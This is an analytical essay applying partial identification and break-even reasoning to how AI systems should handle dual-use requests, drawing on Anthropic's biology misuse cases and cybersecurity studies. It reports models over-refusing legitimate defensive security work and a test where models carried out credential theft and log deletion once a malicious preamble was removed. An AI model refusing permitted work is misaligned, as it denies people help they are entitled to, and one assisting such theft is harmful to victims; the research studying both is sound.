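# Decision rules for AI systems that cannot observe a user's intent

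## Why a system cannot read intent from its data

AI developers have to decide how their systems will respond to requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. A question about a software flaw may come from the engineer who has to repair it or from someone who plans to exploit it. The system can help, refuse or do something in between, and it usually has to choose without learning which of the two is asking. Economists have long studied similar choices, mostly for doctors and governments that must pick a treatment or a policy on incomplete evidence. Two of their tools also apply to AI systems. Partial identification establishes the range of values consistent with the evidence, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Applying these tools to refusals is derived from the theory and has no track record.

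### Five cases from biology

The problem is acute in five cases from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), in which working scientists used the company's Claude models for research that might also have served a weapons programme. In the first, a classifier (a filter that scans requests for dangerous content) blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered a mosquito-borne virus to spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can lead to better vaccines, but it can also make the virus more dangerous. The application appeared to describe civilian research, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators linked the request to a platform that disguised the origin of its traffic and served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company offers no service.

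The other four cases are less stark. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. A reseller's customer had Claude draft a complete grant application in about an hour for a project on weakening a family of viruses. The same knowledge would help someone who wanted to keep the viruses strong. Two more researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with the stated aim of developing medicines, though one told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain substances vague in official progress reports.

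Anthropic did not know what any of this research was for. "We do not assert that they intended harm", the company wrote of the scientists. Volz's New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, on the first case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the report before its release, looked at the same cases but was less reserved, and spoke of "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers".

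Anthropic banned the accounts anyway, used the findings to adjust its safeguards and, in the first case, informed government authorities and other AI laboratories. The operator of the platform was back within days. Anthropic's stated reason for the bans in the venom and toxin cases was that the researchers had used Claude from unsupported regions, which it could establish without knowing the purpose of the research. Volz reports that, given the uncertainty, the company erred on the side of caution because missing a malicious project could have severe consequences. That judgement about which mistake would be worse is not evidence of the scientists' intent.

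### Same input, same answer

Intent, like trustworthiness, is a *latent trait*, a property that people cannot observe directly and have to infer from something else. Sometimes even the sender of a request does not know how the help will be used. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive science. The decision to help depends on how the help will be used, so "the sender" has to include whoever directs the work.

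A *request class* is the set of all requests that look the same to the system, given everything available to it about the text, the context and the account. The *misuse rate* of a class, written p, is the share of its requests whose sender would use the help to do harm. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive chatbot guardrails, uses an identically worded query in two scenarios. The query asks for ways to make fire without matches. In one scenario, the sender is preparing for a camping trip and wants to learn survival skills; in the other, the sender is planning a crime in a remote area and wants to be able to burn the evidence.

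The system's input, x, consists of the message, the conversation before it, and the history of the account. The system's response depends only on x. If the camper and the criminal send the same message after the same conversation, from accounts with the same history, x is identical for both, and so is the response. If the system picks its response partly at random, both senders still have the same chance of getting each response. A more capable model may extract more from x and so distinguish senders that a weaker model would treat alike, but it still cannot distinguish senders whose x is identical.

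Suppose, with invented numbers, that a class contains 1,000 requests, that 20 of the senders mean harm, and that no filter can pick out the 20. Helping everyone leads to 20 mistakes, refusing everyone leads to 980, and helping a random half leads to about 500, because it refuses about 490 honest people and helps about 10 who mean harm. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its venom and toxin cases, most of which its classifier let through by design. It concluded that in highly technical *dual-use* areas, where the same knowledge serves good and bad ends, nobody can reliably identify the user's intent, so a classifier alone cannot both enable the benefit and prevent the harm.

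The best of the three policies depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and on the figure of 20, which a real operator does not know.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Collecting more transcripts reduces *sampling error*, which comes from having seen only some of the cases, but it cannot solve an *identification problem*, which is a gap in knowledge that remains however large the sample becomes. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with the first formal statement of the distinction, in 1949. Koopmans used a thought experiment in which we know the complete probability distribution of everything we could observe, as though we had made infinitely many observations. Anything we still could not work out is an identification problem.

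Election polls show how large the gap can be. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss polling from May 2024 in which 54.4% of respondents favoured Donald Trump and the response rate was below 1.4%. More interviews would reduce the sampling error, from about three percentage points with 1,000 respondents to about 0.3 with 100,000. But the poll does not show whom the people who didn't respond favoured. If none of them favoured Trump, his support in the whole population was 0.7%, and if all of them did, it was 99.4%. The respondents' answers rule out nothing in between, and a hundred times as many interviews at the same response rate would not narrow that interval.

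Only a different kind of data, or an assumption, can narrow the interval. Pollsters usually assume that people who do not respond resemble respondents of the same background, which returns the estimate to 54.4%. Dominitz and Manski do not find this credible, citing what Manski has called the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the inference. A weaker assumption would be that respondents and nonrespondents differ by no more than a stated amount, which simple formulas can turn into a narrower interval. Support for Trump is then *partially identified*, meaning that the data and the assumption together limit it to a set of values, the *identified set*, but not to a single value.

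Requests to an AI system have the same structure, with intent in place of the vote. For most requests, nobody finds out what the sender intended. When the system helps, the sender uses the answer where the system cannot see it. When the system refuses, the sender never gets to use the answer. Dominitz and Manski call this kind of missing outcome logically unobservable. For example, when a patient receives one treatment, nobody can observe what the other would have done. Intent becomes known in a small, unrepresentative set of cases, when senders state it or investigators catch them.

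Under Koopmans's test, even if the operator knew the exact frequency of every possible message and account history, it could not derive what share of the people asking the question about fire are campers. It would know only how often the question arrives. An operator who trains a classifier on the cases that came to light, and then reads its output as the misuse rate for everybody, is making the same assumption as the pollsters.

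### Traces of intent

An interval from 0.7% to 99.4% reflects total ignorance about the people who did not respond. For most request classes, that would be an exaggeration, because intent often leaves some trace.

The clearest evidence of intent is a stated aim. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 14,727 questions about digital security and privacy in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and closely analysed 450 of them, 50 from each of nine topics. In 31 of the 450, or 6.9%, the user wanted help with something harmful or offensive. Some were open about this, including one who asked how best to gather information about a contact without the contact noticing. Others presented the request as legitimate work. One prompt cast the model as a security consultant and asked for 100 ways to attack a web browser, so that "we"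 could review and fix them. Either a defender or an attacker could have sent that prompt, and Kim and colleagues conclude that in such boundary cases the model has "little surface signal to tell them apart".

The 6.9% is not a misuse rate. The researchers sampled each topic equally, regardless of its share of the traffic, and left out conversations already flagged as toxic. More importantly, they sorted prompts by what the text asked for and could not tell what the senders did next.

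*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of test prompts, each of which words the same underlying task in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious way. Human annotators accepted the intended label for every benign and every malicious version, so intent is easy to read when the wording expresses it. For the ambiguous versions, the dataset records a plausible innocent use and a misuse risk. There is no fact about which is correct, because a language model wrote the prompts and no real person sent them. A real sender who means harm and has any idea how filters work will choose the ambiguous wording, so the people the operator most needs information about are the most likely to withhold it. Similarly, Anthropic says of its own cases that open malice is often evidence that an actor is not very sophisticated.

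Evidence outside the wording of a request is harder to interpret. In the biology cases, it included the military institute, the disguised traffic and the deliberately vague progress reports. Each raises suspicion but also has a possible innocent explanation. A scientist in a country without access to Claude, for example, has a reason to hide their location whatever the research is about. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of states it regards as adversaries, it counted about 35 separate projects, and most were routine research with civilian aims. The institution alone is therefore a weak guide to intent. Identity checks and account history can add evidence, at least until users adapt to them.

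So the operator usually knows something about p, but not enough to put a number on it. Dominitz and Manski describe two errors in this situation. The first is "incredible certitude", a strong belief without a credible foundation, such as a precise misuse rate that rests on an unexamined assumption. The second is nihilism, their term for treating everything as possible and throwing away credible information. An operator who ignored the military institute because it proved nothing would make this second error.

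### Risk and ambiguity

An operator can know the odds of misuse without knowing what a particular sender intends. If it knew that 20 in every 1,000 senders in a class meant harm, it would be like an insurer, who can set premiums without knowing which houses will burn. Economists call this *risk*, meaning that the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known. Under *ambiguity*, also called deep uncertainty or Knightian uncertainty (after the economist Frank Knight), the probabilities are themselves in doubt. The decision maker has only a set of possibilities with no odds attached. Request classes with a partially identified misuse rate fall under ambiguity.

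*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the standard illustration. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A second holds exactly 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. By Ellsberg's informal count, most people would rather bet on the second urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability can account for both preferences. Preferring the second urn for red implies that red has a chance below one half in the first urn, and preferring it for black implies the same of black, but the two chances have to add up to one.

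Ellsberg was arguing against the position, associated with Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, that a rational person's bets always reveal probabilities, so all uncertainty reduces to risk. A defender of that position can reply that the people in the example are making a mistake; Ellsberg attributes to Howard Raiffa the view that they need more drill in the axioms. The same dispute arises for AI systems. An operator can put a subjective probability on each possible misuse rate and maximise expected welfare, but Dominitz and Manski object that there is commonly little credible basis for choosing those probabilities. Their objection matters only where the answer changes with the probabilities chosen, and checking whether it does takes some work.

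The operator first estimates how much good the help does when the user is honest and how much harm it does when the user is not. These values determine the break-even rate, the misuse rate at which helping and refusing are equally good. Next the operator bounds the actual misuse rate, p, using whatever data and assumptions it can defend. If the whole range lies on one side of the break-even rate, one response is better at every misuse rate still possible, and the operator does not need to settle on a single probability. If the range straddles the break-even rate, the operator has to choose a criterion, such as minimax regret, and give reasons for it, because decision theory does not single out one criterion as correct. The operator can then compare the resulting rule with its alternatives, especially the familiar filter that computes one probability of misuse and acts when it crosses a threshold.

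## Putting values on helping and refusing

### One response for the whole class

Senders who look alike get the same response, so the operator is choosing a policy for everyone who sends the request and does not have to decide whether any particular sender is honest. Anthropic applies this reasoning in Claude's constitution, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Because Claude usually cannot verify who is writing, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the message in that context and ask which response policy would be best overall. Under this approach, Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the help to hurt people. It should help with other tasks even if most senders mean ill, because the possible harm is small or the benefits are large.

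OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for its own models, includes a case in which a user who describes himself as a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his mind about how to vote. OpenAI wants the model to offer general arguments but no persuasion tailored to him, even though he asked for it, because otherwise anyone could "circumvent the policy by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate". Even if the father is sincere, he gets a less useful answer because other people could send the same words in order to manipulate someone.

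### The break-even rate

Let refusing be worth 0. Helping an honest sender is worth b, and helping a malicious one is worth −h. In a class with misuse rate p, a share 1 − p of the senders are honest, so the expected gain from helping, per request, is

(1 − p)b − ph = b − p(b + h).

The gain is positive as long as p is below the break-even rate,

p* = b/(b + h).

In an invented class of questions about a software flaw, b = 1 and h = 99, so the break-even rate is 1/100, or 1%. If 5 of every 1,000 senders mean harm, helping everyone gains 995 and loses 495, so the system should help. If 20 of every 1,000 do, helping everyone gains 980 and loses 1,980, so the system should refuse, even though 98% of the people it turns away are honest.

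Only the ratio of h to b affects the break-even rate p*, so both can be measured in dollars, hours or any other shared unit. If h is 1,000,000 and b is still 1, p* falls to 1 in 1,000,001. Two malicious senders in a million are then enough to justify refusing everyone, including the 999,998 who are not malicious.

Scoring refusal at zero is only a choice of baseline. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark that weights a model's factual errors by their consequences, gives +1 for an appropriate refusal as well as for a correct answer. An operator could also credit each refusal of a malicious sender with h and score helping that sender at 0. The break-even rate would be the same, because it depends only on the difference in value between helping and refusing each kind of sender. b should include any losses that refusal causes honest people, such as the time they spend looking elsewhere.

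Doctors have used the same formula for decades, and Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace it to work by Pauker and Kassirer from 1975. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient is ill should treat if the probability of illness exceeds a threshold, which *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives as 1/(1 + B/H). Here B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill, and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. If we replace illness with malice and treatment with refusal, B becomes h, H becomes b, and the threshold becomes b/(b + h). Dominitz and Manski apply the same structure to loans, pre-trial release and fraud detection. They also note that people often use one conventional threshold, such as one half, for every group. In the payoff model, one half is right only when b and h are equal.

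### Counting only what the help adds

Both b and h measure the difference that the help makes, so h excludes any damage that a malicious sender would have done without the model's answer.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much AI adds to the harm from cyberattacks. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, once with AI and once without, and counts only the difference. AI can add to the harm by raising any of the three factors.

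Some invented dollar amounts show how much the subtraction matters. Suppose that a successful attack costs the victim $495,000, and that a malicious sender has a 10% chance of success without the model and an 11% chance with it. The help adds one percentage point, so h is $4,950. If the same help saves an honest engineer $50 worth of work, h is 99 times b and the break-even rate is 1%, as before. An operator who counted the whole expected damage of the assisted attack would put h at $54,450. The break-even rate would drop to about 0.09%, and the operator would have the model refuse many classes of request that it should help with.

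Researchers who study weapons risks call the added capability *uplift*. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper from Amazon on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, defines it as the marginal increase in a non-expert's ability attributable to the model. Judging how dangerous an answer looks is therefore not enough to measure h. The paper also distinguishes between help with writing a plan from scratch and help with refining an existing one. The same answer may help one malicious sender a lot and another only a little, so h has to be an average over the malicious senders in the class.

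The subtraction applies to b as well. If honest and malicious senders can both find the answer with a search engine, both values are small and the choice matters little. The break-even rate changes when one group has better alternatives than the other. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that attackers have the better alternatives in cybersecurity, because they can use models without safety training while defenders inside organisations depend on models that have it. If so, h is smaller relative to b and the system should help more readily. But the argument works only for tasks that the unrestricted models can do, since an attacker who needs the strongest model available has no good substitute.

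The paper also indicates how often refusals hurt honest people. Campbell and colleagues analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defended live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, so p was zero and any refusal was a loss. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting deflections and watered-down answers as refusals. For system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attacker finds them, the rate was 43.8%. These rates measure how often defenders lost b, but the size of b depends on what a defender can do after a refusal. A person can rephrase the request or do the work by hand, whereas an automated agent may fail, perhaps in the middle of an attack.

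### Estimating the values from the content of a request

The most detailed method for estimating b and h in cybersecurity comes from the AI security company Irregular. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, had experts rate requests on five dimensions while ignoring anything the sender said about their purpose. The experts then looked for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment, and revised the dimensions until they could find no other obvious pairs. The framework does not include a break-even rate, but the last column of the table shows where each rating would enter one.

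| Dimension | What it measures | Levels | Place in the payoff model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | 4, from almost none to near-full automation | h |
| Offensive risk | The harm to expect if the intent is offensive | 5, from negligible to catastrophic | h |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the response supplies | 4, from non-expert to expert | b and h, as a guide to what senders could do without the model |
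| Defensive benefit | How much the response improves the user's security | 4, from negligible to essential | b |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such a request | 5, from extremely rare to extremely common | p |

Linder and colleagues compare two nearly identical requests for a way to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco Meraki network device. Although standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same category, the researchers rate the Windows request as low risk, within an apprentice's ability and quite common among legitimate users. They rate the Cisco request as medium risk, expert-level and quite uncommon, partly because such devices have weaker means of detecting an intruder. In the payoff model, the Cisco request has a higher h and probably a higher p, both of which strengthen the case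 for refusing it.

The ratings still have to be converted into numbers. The break-even rate depends on how much worse "high" risk is than "medium", and the scale does not show whether it is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Linder and colleagues suggest combining the attacks that a response could support either by averaging them or by taking the worst case. Calculating an expected gain requires the average, weighted by how likely each attack is. That average is hard to estimate because a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage.

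Defensive benefit is also narrower than b. The experts rated a request to convert image files as negligible on this dimension, since it has nothing to do with security, but the person who needs the files converted still benefits. To estimate p, an operator needs to know how often both legitimate and malicious users make a request, and the framework covers only legitimate use. Linder and colleagues list the frequency of malicious use as a possible extension and suggest that the ratio of the two frequencies may matter more than legitimate use alone.

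They also report a test of how much a stated purpose affects current models. Two prompts contain the same instructions to use a set of cloud credentials to find files whose names suggest passwords, download them, and delete the last day's activity logs. Only the preambles differ, and one is openly malicious. Three frontier models, not named in the paper, refused the malicious version and complied with the other.

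Linder and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency, since the technical substance is the same. The payoff model supports them only in part. The preamble changes p but not b or h. Requests that state a malicious purpose belong to a different class from requests that state none, and a system may be right to refuse the first and help with the second. Here, though, the compliance looks wrong. The experts judged that the actions would carry out core steps of a theft, that the risk was moderate, and that legitimate users would rarely ask for them. With a modest b and a substantial h, the break-even rate is low, and an attacker can get into the class with no stated purpose just by leaving out the preamble.

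A preamble can also count against an honest sender. In the competition data, the models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation (for example, by stating that the sender was on the defending team) and 11.6% of those that did not. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statements from the refused prompts and retried the same tasks, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Raising p in response to such a claim makes sense if attackers make it more often than defenders do. The competition had no malicious senders, so its data cannot show whether this is true.

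### Whose losses count

The formula doesn't specify whose gains and losses to include in b and h. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first version of the document in 2024, names three objectives: to assist developers and users, to benefit humanity, and to reflect well on OpenAI. Each objective suggests counting the gains and losses of different parties.

Suppose the company in the running example counts only its own gains and losses. If it receives a fifth of the benefit as revenue and bears a tenth of the harm through fines and lost reputation, its break-even rate is 0.2/(0.2 + 9.9), or about 2%. It would then help with some requests that society would want it to refuse. But self-interest can also make a company too cautious. If it receives only a fiftieth of the benefit and would bear half of the harm in a scandal, its break-even rate is about 0.04%, and it would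 turn away many people it ought to help.

An operator who counts everybody must still decide how much weight to give each person's gains and losses. Victims of misuse never agreed to the risk, while the users who benefit chose to use the system, so an operator might give victims' losses double weight. That would raise h to 198 and halve the break-even rate to about 0.5%. The payoff model also gives no credit for what a malicious sender gains from a crime, which is a moral assumption most people would accept.

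The value h should include losses from misuse, whether or not the AI is responsible for them. OpenAI wants its model to list common shoplifting methods for someone who claims to run a small shop, although thieves could use the same list. It considers any resulting theft "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". That may be a fair way to assign blame, but a shopkeeper whose goods are stolen loses the same amount whoever is responsible.

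### Harms that seem beyond price

For the worst harms, many people will refuse to assign values at all, partly because evidence is lacking. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a limit for biological risk and found the data too limited to support one. Even for cybercrime, where data are better, they cite an estimate of $500 billion in annual worldwide damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion.

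An operator can sometimes decide without knowing h exactly. If b is 1 and h is between 10,000 and 1,000,000, the break-even rate is between about one in a million and one in 10,000. An operator who is confident that more than one sender in 10,000 means harm should refuse, wherever h falls in that range.

The other reason is moral. On this view, nobody should weigh mass death against the convenience of users at all, and a developer should simply prohibit certain kinds of help. The usual reply is that the prohibition itself implies a price. Refusing is the better response only if p is at least b/(b + h), and rearranging this gives

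h ≥ b(1 − p)/p.

An operator that refuses a class of requests because it believes one sender in 10,000 is malicious therefore acts as if the harm were at least 9,999 times the benefit. Medical guidelines imply similar ratios. The American Society of Clinical Oncology has recommended considering a preventive drug for women whose predicted risk of invasive breast cancer within five years is above 1.66%. If that threshold is the break-even point, the drug does about 59 times as much good for a woman who would have developed cancer as it does harm to one who would not.

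A defender of prohibitions can answer that the rule holds whatever the odds. In *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, the philosopher Michael Huemer sets out three positions such a defender could take on actions that only might cause the forbidden harm. The first is to tolerate no risk at all. For an AI system, that would rule out helping with most of chemistry and biology, since almost any fact has some chance of helping a poisoner. The second is to apply the prohibition only when the harm is certain, but a system that cannot observe intent is never certain, so the prohibition would never apply. The third is to apply it only when the probability of harm passes some threshold. For any given benefit, setting that threshold amounts to putting a finite value on avoiding the harm.

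In practice, prohibitions allow some risk. OpenAI forbids its model from giving a precise recipe for methamphetamine and states that this "applies regardless of context", but it permits a general overview of the drug and its chemical components. It accepts the risk that the overview might slightly help someone make the drug.

The reply does not settle the moral question, though. A fixed threshold that ignores the size of the benefit implies a different trade-off between harm and benefit in each class, but someone who never meant to trade lives against convenience need not be troubled by that. Expected-value reasoning also has problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that it may give implausible weight to tiny probabilities of astronomically bad outcomes and may struggle to accommodate absolute moral constraints.

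Some prohibitions are easy to justify without an enormous h. OpenAI prohibits only sexual material involving minors in every circumstance. Producing it has almost no legitimate benefit, so the break-even rate is close to zero whatever value one puts on the harm. Fixed rules are also harder to talk a model out of. A user who claims that thousands of people will die unless the model complies is in effect trying to inflate b, and OpenAI tells its models not to be drawn into such arguments. When h is a million times b, an operator who wants to help has to be confident that fewer than one sender in a million means harm, and very few operators could show that.

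## Bounding the share of requests that are malicious

An operator can study the misuse rate of a request class by auditing past requests. Investigators try to establish whether each sender used the system's help to do harm or, if the system refused, would have done so. They won't be able to settle some cases, and the misuse rate depends on those cases too. Dominitz and Manski give a short argument, which Manski first published in 1989, for finding the range of misuse rates that are possible given an incomplete audit.

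### The bounds

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that investigators audit every request in the class from the running example, 100,000 questions about the software flaw, so there is no sampling error. As before, b = 1, h = 99 and the break-even rate is 1%. The investigators confirm misuse in 200 cases (0.2%), conclude that 96,800 senders were honest, and cannot resolve the other 3,000 (3%).

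Write r for the share of cases they resolve, m₁ for the malicious share of the resolved cases, and m₀ for the malicious share of the unresolved ones. By the law of total probability, the overall rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their size:

p = m₁r + m₀(1 − r).

The audit gives r = 97% and m₁ = 200/97,000, or about 0.21%, so the first term is 0.2%. It gives no information about m₀, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes produces the bounds

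m₁r ≤ p ≤ m₁r + (1 − r),

which here run from 0.2% to 3.2%. The rate is 0.2% if all 3,000 unresolved senders were honest and 3.2% if all of them meant harm. Every rate in between corresponds to some mixture.

The width of the interval is 1 − r, the share of cases that the investigators did not resolve. If they had found more misuse among the cases they resolved, the whole interval would have moved up without narrowing. Auditing ten times as many requests would not narrow it either, unless the investigators resolved a larger share of them.

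The interval contains the break-even rate, so the audit can't determine whether the system should help. If p is 0.2%, helping everyone gains 800 per 1,000 requests, and if p is 3.2%, it loses 2,200. The same audit could be enough with a different h. If h were 19, the break-even rate would be 5%, which is above the whole interval, so the system should help. If h were 999, the break-even rate would be 0.1%, and the system should refuse because the confirmed cases alone exceed that rate.

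These bounds assume that the investigators' verdicts are correct, but some of the 96,800 clearances may be wrong, because finding no sign of harm does not establish that there was none. A stricter team might clear only 60,000 of the senders and leave 39,800 cases unresolved, and the interval would then run from 0.2% to 40%. An audit can therefore produce a narrow interval just by clearing people too easily.

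### Why cases stay unresolved

The first reason is that operators cannot see how senders use the answers. Other fields face milder forms of this problem. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) describes a hospital that wants to test a model for predicting complications within 30 days. The hospital does not know what happened to patients who went elsewhere for later care, but it can find out by linking its records with other providers'. An AI operator has few records of crimes that it could link to conversations.

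The second reason is that refusals create a *selective labels* problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give bail and credit as examples. A court learns whether a defendant would commit an offence before trial only if it releases the defendant, and a lender observes repayment only on the loans it makes. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists about a dozen other settings where researchers have encountered the problem, including social media moderation. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process that the system is supposed to improve.

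Mansouri shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose outcomes are visible for a quarter of a population and half of the visible outcomes are bad. A filter that labels everyone harmless and a filter that labels everyone malicious each have a 50% error rate on the visible cases. If all the hidden outcomes are good, the first filter misclassifies 12.5% of the population and the second misclassifies 87.5%. If all the hidden outcomes are bad, the figures swap, even though the records are the same in both cases.

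After releasing a defendant, the court usually learns what it wanted to know, but an AI operator usually doesn't find out whether a sender it helped was malicious.

The third reason is that investigators choose which cases to examine and sensibly start with the suspicious ones. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion *verification bias*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting acute heart disease, traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on diagnostic tests whose accuracy had been checked only in patients selected for a definitive examination. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of the 100,000 requests, and investigators examine only those and confirm misuse in 200. The misuse rate among the examined cases is 20%, which is a poor guide to the rate in the whole class. The filter also appears to have caught every malicious sender, because nobody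 checked the requests it let through. Without further assumptions, this audit puts p between 0.2% and 99.2%. The lower bound is the same as in the full audit, since both caught the same 200 people, but the upper bound is too high to be of much use.

### Working from confirmed misuse alone

Many operators have no audit, only a list of accounts they caught and a much larger number about which they know nothing in particular. Machine-learning researchers study this situation as *learning from positive and unlabelled data*, where "positive" means a confirmed case of whatever they are looking for. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of the field, compares it to medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but not those a patient does not have. A patient with no diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may never have taken a test.

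Let c be the detection rate, the share of malicious senders whom the operator confirms as malicious. The confirmed share of all requests is then p times c, so

p = (confirmed share)/c.

The confirmed share in the running example is 0.2%. If the operator catches everyone who means harm, p is also 0.2%. If it catches one in five, p is 1%, the break-even rate, and if it catches one in 16, p is 3.2%, the upper bound from the audit. An operator with no audit could still ask whether it catches more than a fifth of malicious senders, but it couldn't tell from the list of caught accounts.

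Bekker and Davis go through the assumptions that researchers use to fill this gap. The one they call the simplest and most naive treats every unlabelled case as negative, which amounts to setting c at 100%. An operator makes this assumption whenever it reports its number of confirmed cases as the amount of misuse. The most popular assumption is that the labelled cases are *selected completely at random* from all the positive ones. If that holds, an operator can train a model to predict which cases get a label, then divide its output by c to get the correct probability that a case is positive, but someone still has to supply c. A more general assumption, *selected at random*, lets the chance of a label depend on the recorded attributes of the case. It is more plausible but harder to use, because the operator needs a detection rate for every combination of attributes.

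A fourth assumption, the *probabilistic gap*, resembles misuse more closely. It holds that positive cases that look like negative ones are less likely to be labeled, just as careful criminals are less likely to be caught. Bekker and Davis show that a model trained on such labels still ranks cases in the right order, although its probabilities are too low. An operator would then be able to rank request classes by misuse rate without knowing the rate for any of them. The ranking fails, however, if skilled attackers gather in one class where they are hard to catch, because that class could have a high misuse rate but very few confirmed cases.

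Some methods avoid asking how cases came to be labelled by assuming *separability*, meaning that some model could tell positive from negative cases perfectly. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that this assumption fails when the attributes do not contain enough information to determine whether a case is positive. It fails by definition for senders in the same request class, such as the camper and the criminal.

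### Adding assumptions one at a time

In the running example, the audit doesn't settle whether the rate is above or below 1%, so the operator has to investigate further, assume something about the 3,000 unresolved cases, or choose a response without knowing. Under Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. Manski and Dominitz recommend starting with the weakest assumptions and strengthening them step by step, or starting with strong ones and relaxing them, to see which assumption the conclusion depends on.

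The next step up from assuming nothing is a *bounded-variation* assumption, which caps the difference between the average outcome in the cases people can see and the average in the cases they cannot. For instance, the operator might assume that the malicious share is at most 20 percentage points higher among unresolved cases than among resolved ones. The malicious share of unresolved cases, m₀, is then at most 20.2%, and p is at most 0.2% + 3% × 20.2%, or about 0.81%. That is below the break-even rate, so the system should help. With a cap of 30 points, the upper bound on p is 1.11%, which is above the break-even rate, so the assumption does not settle whether the system should help.

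Mansouri instead caps the ratio between the odds in hidden cases and the odds in observed ones. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. The cap, written Γ, is the largest factor by which the two odds may differ in either direction. If half the observed outcomes are bad and Γ is 2, between a third and two thirds of the hidden outcomes are bad. Mansouri uses the cap to bound the worst errors of a predictive model, but it works equally well for a misuse rate. Among the resolved cases in the audit, the odds of malice are 200 to 96,800, or 1 to 484. With Γ at 100, the odds among the unresolved cases are at most 100 to 484, so m₀ is at most 17.1%.

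The strongest assumption in common use is that data are *missing at random*, meaning that among similar cases, whether investigators resolved a case is unrelated to whether the sender meant harm. This is the same as setting Γ to 1. The unresolved cases then have the same malicious share as the resolved ones, and the interval shrinks to a single number.

| Assumption about the unresolved cases | Malicious share among them | Misuse rate of the class |
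|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 0.20% to 3.20% |
| At most 30 percentage points above the resolved cases | 0% to 30.2% | 0.20% to 1.11% |
| At most 20 percentage points above | 0% to 20.2% | 0.20% to 0.81% |
| Odds within a factor of 100 | 0.002% to 17.1% | 0.20% to 0.71% |
| Odds within a factor of 10 | 0.02% to 2.0% | 0.20% to 0.26% |
| Missing at random | 0.21% | 0.21% |

Each row assumes more than the one above it. The operator can stop at the third row because the rows below it lead to the same decision. Using a single number requires a much stronger assumption and has no practical benefit.

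The audit data cannot show which row is true. Mansouri requires the analyst to declare Γ and then support that choice with knowledge of the field or with further outcomes. Liu and colleagues cover the two ends of the scale, deriving a set of possible answers when they place no restriction on which outcomes are visible, and a single answer when data are missing at random and every kind of case has some chance of being observed.

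A system that refuses every request in a class violates that second condition, called *overlap*. Nobody can observe what the senders would have done with help, so there are no resolved cases to compare with the unresolved ones. A blanket refusal therefore prevents anyone from gathering the evidence that might have shown it to be a mistake.

### Are unresolved cases like the resolved ones?

Analysts usually justify assuming that data are missing at random by pointing to how much they have recorded. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Donald Rubin, who argued in 1977 that the more background variables an investigator records, the more confident the investigator can be that those variables will reflect any difference between respondents and nonrespondents. An AI company could similarly argue that it has the whole conversation, the account history and the payment details, so two cases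 that match on all of these ought to be much the same, whether or not anyone resolved them.

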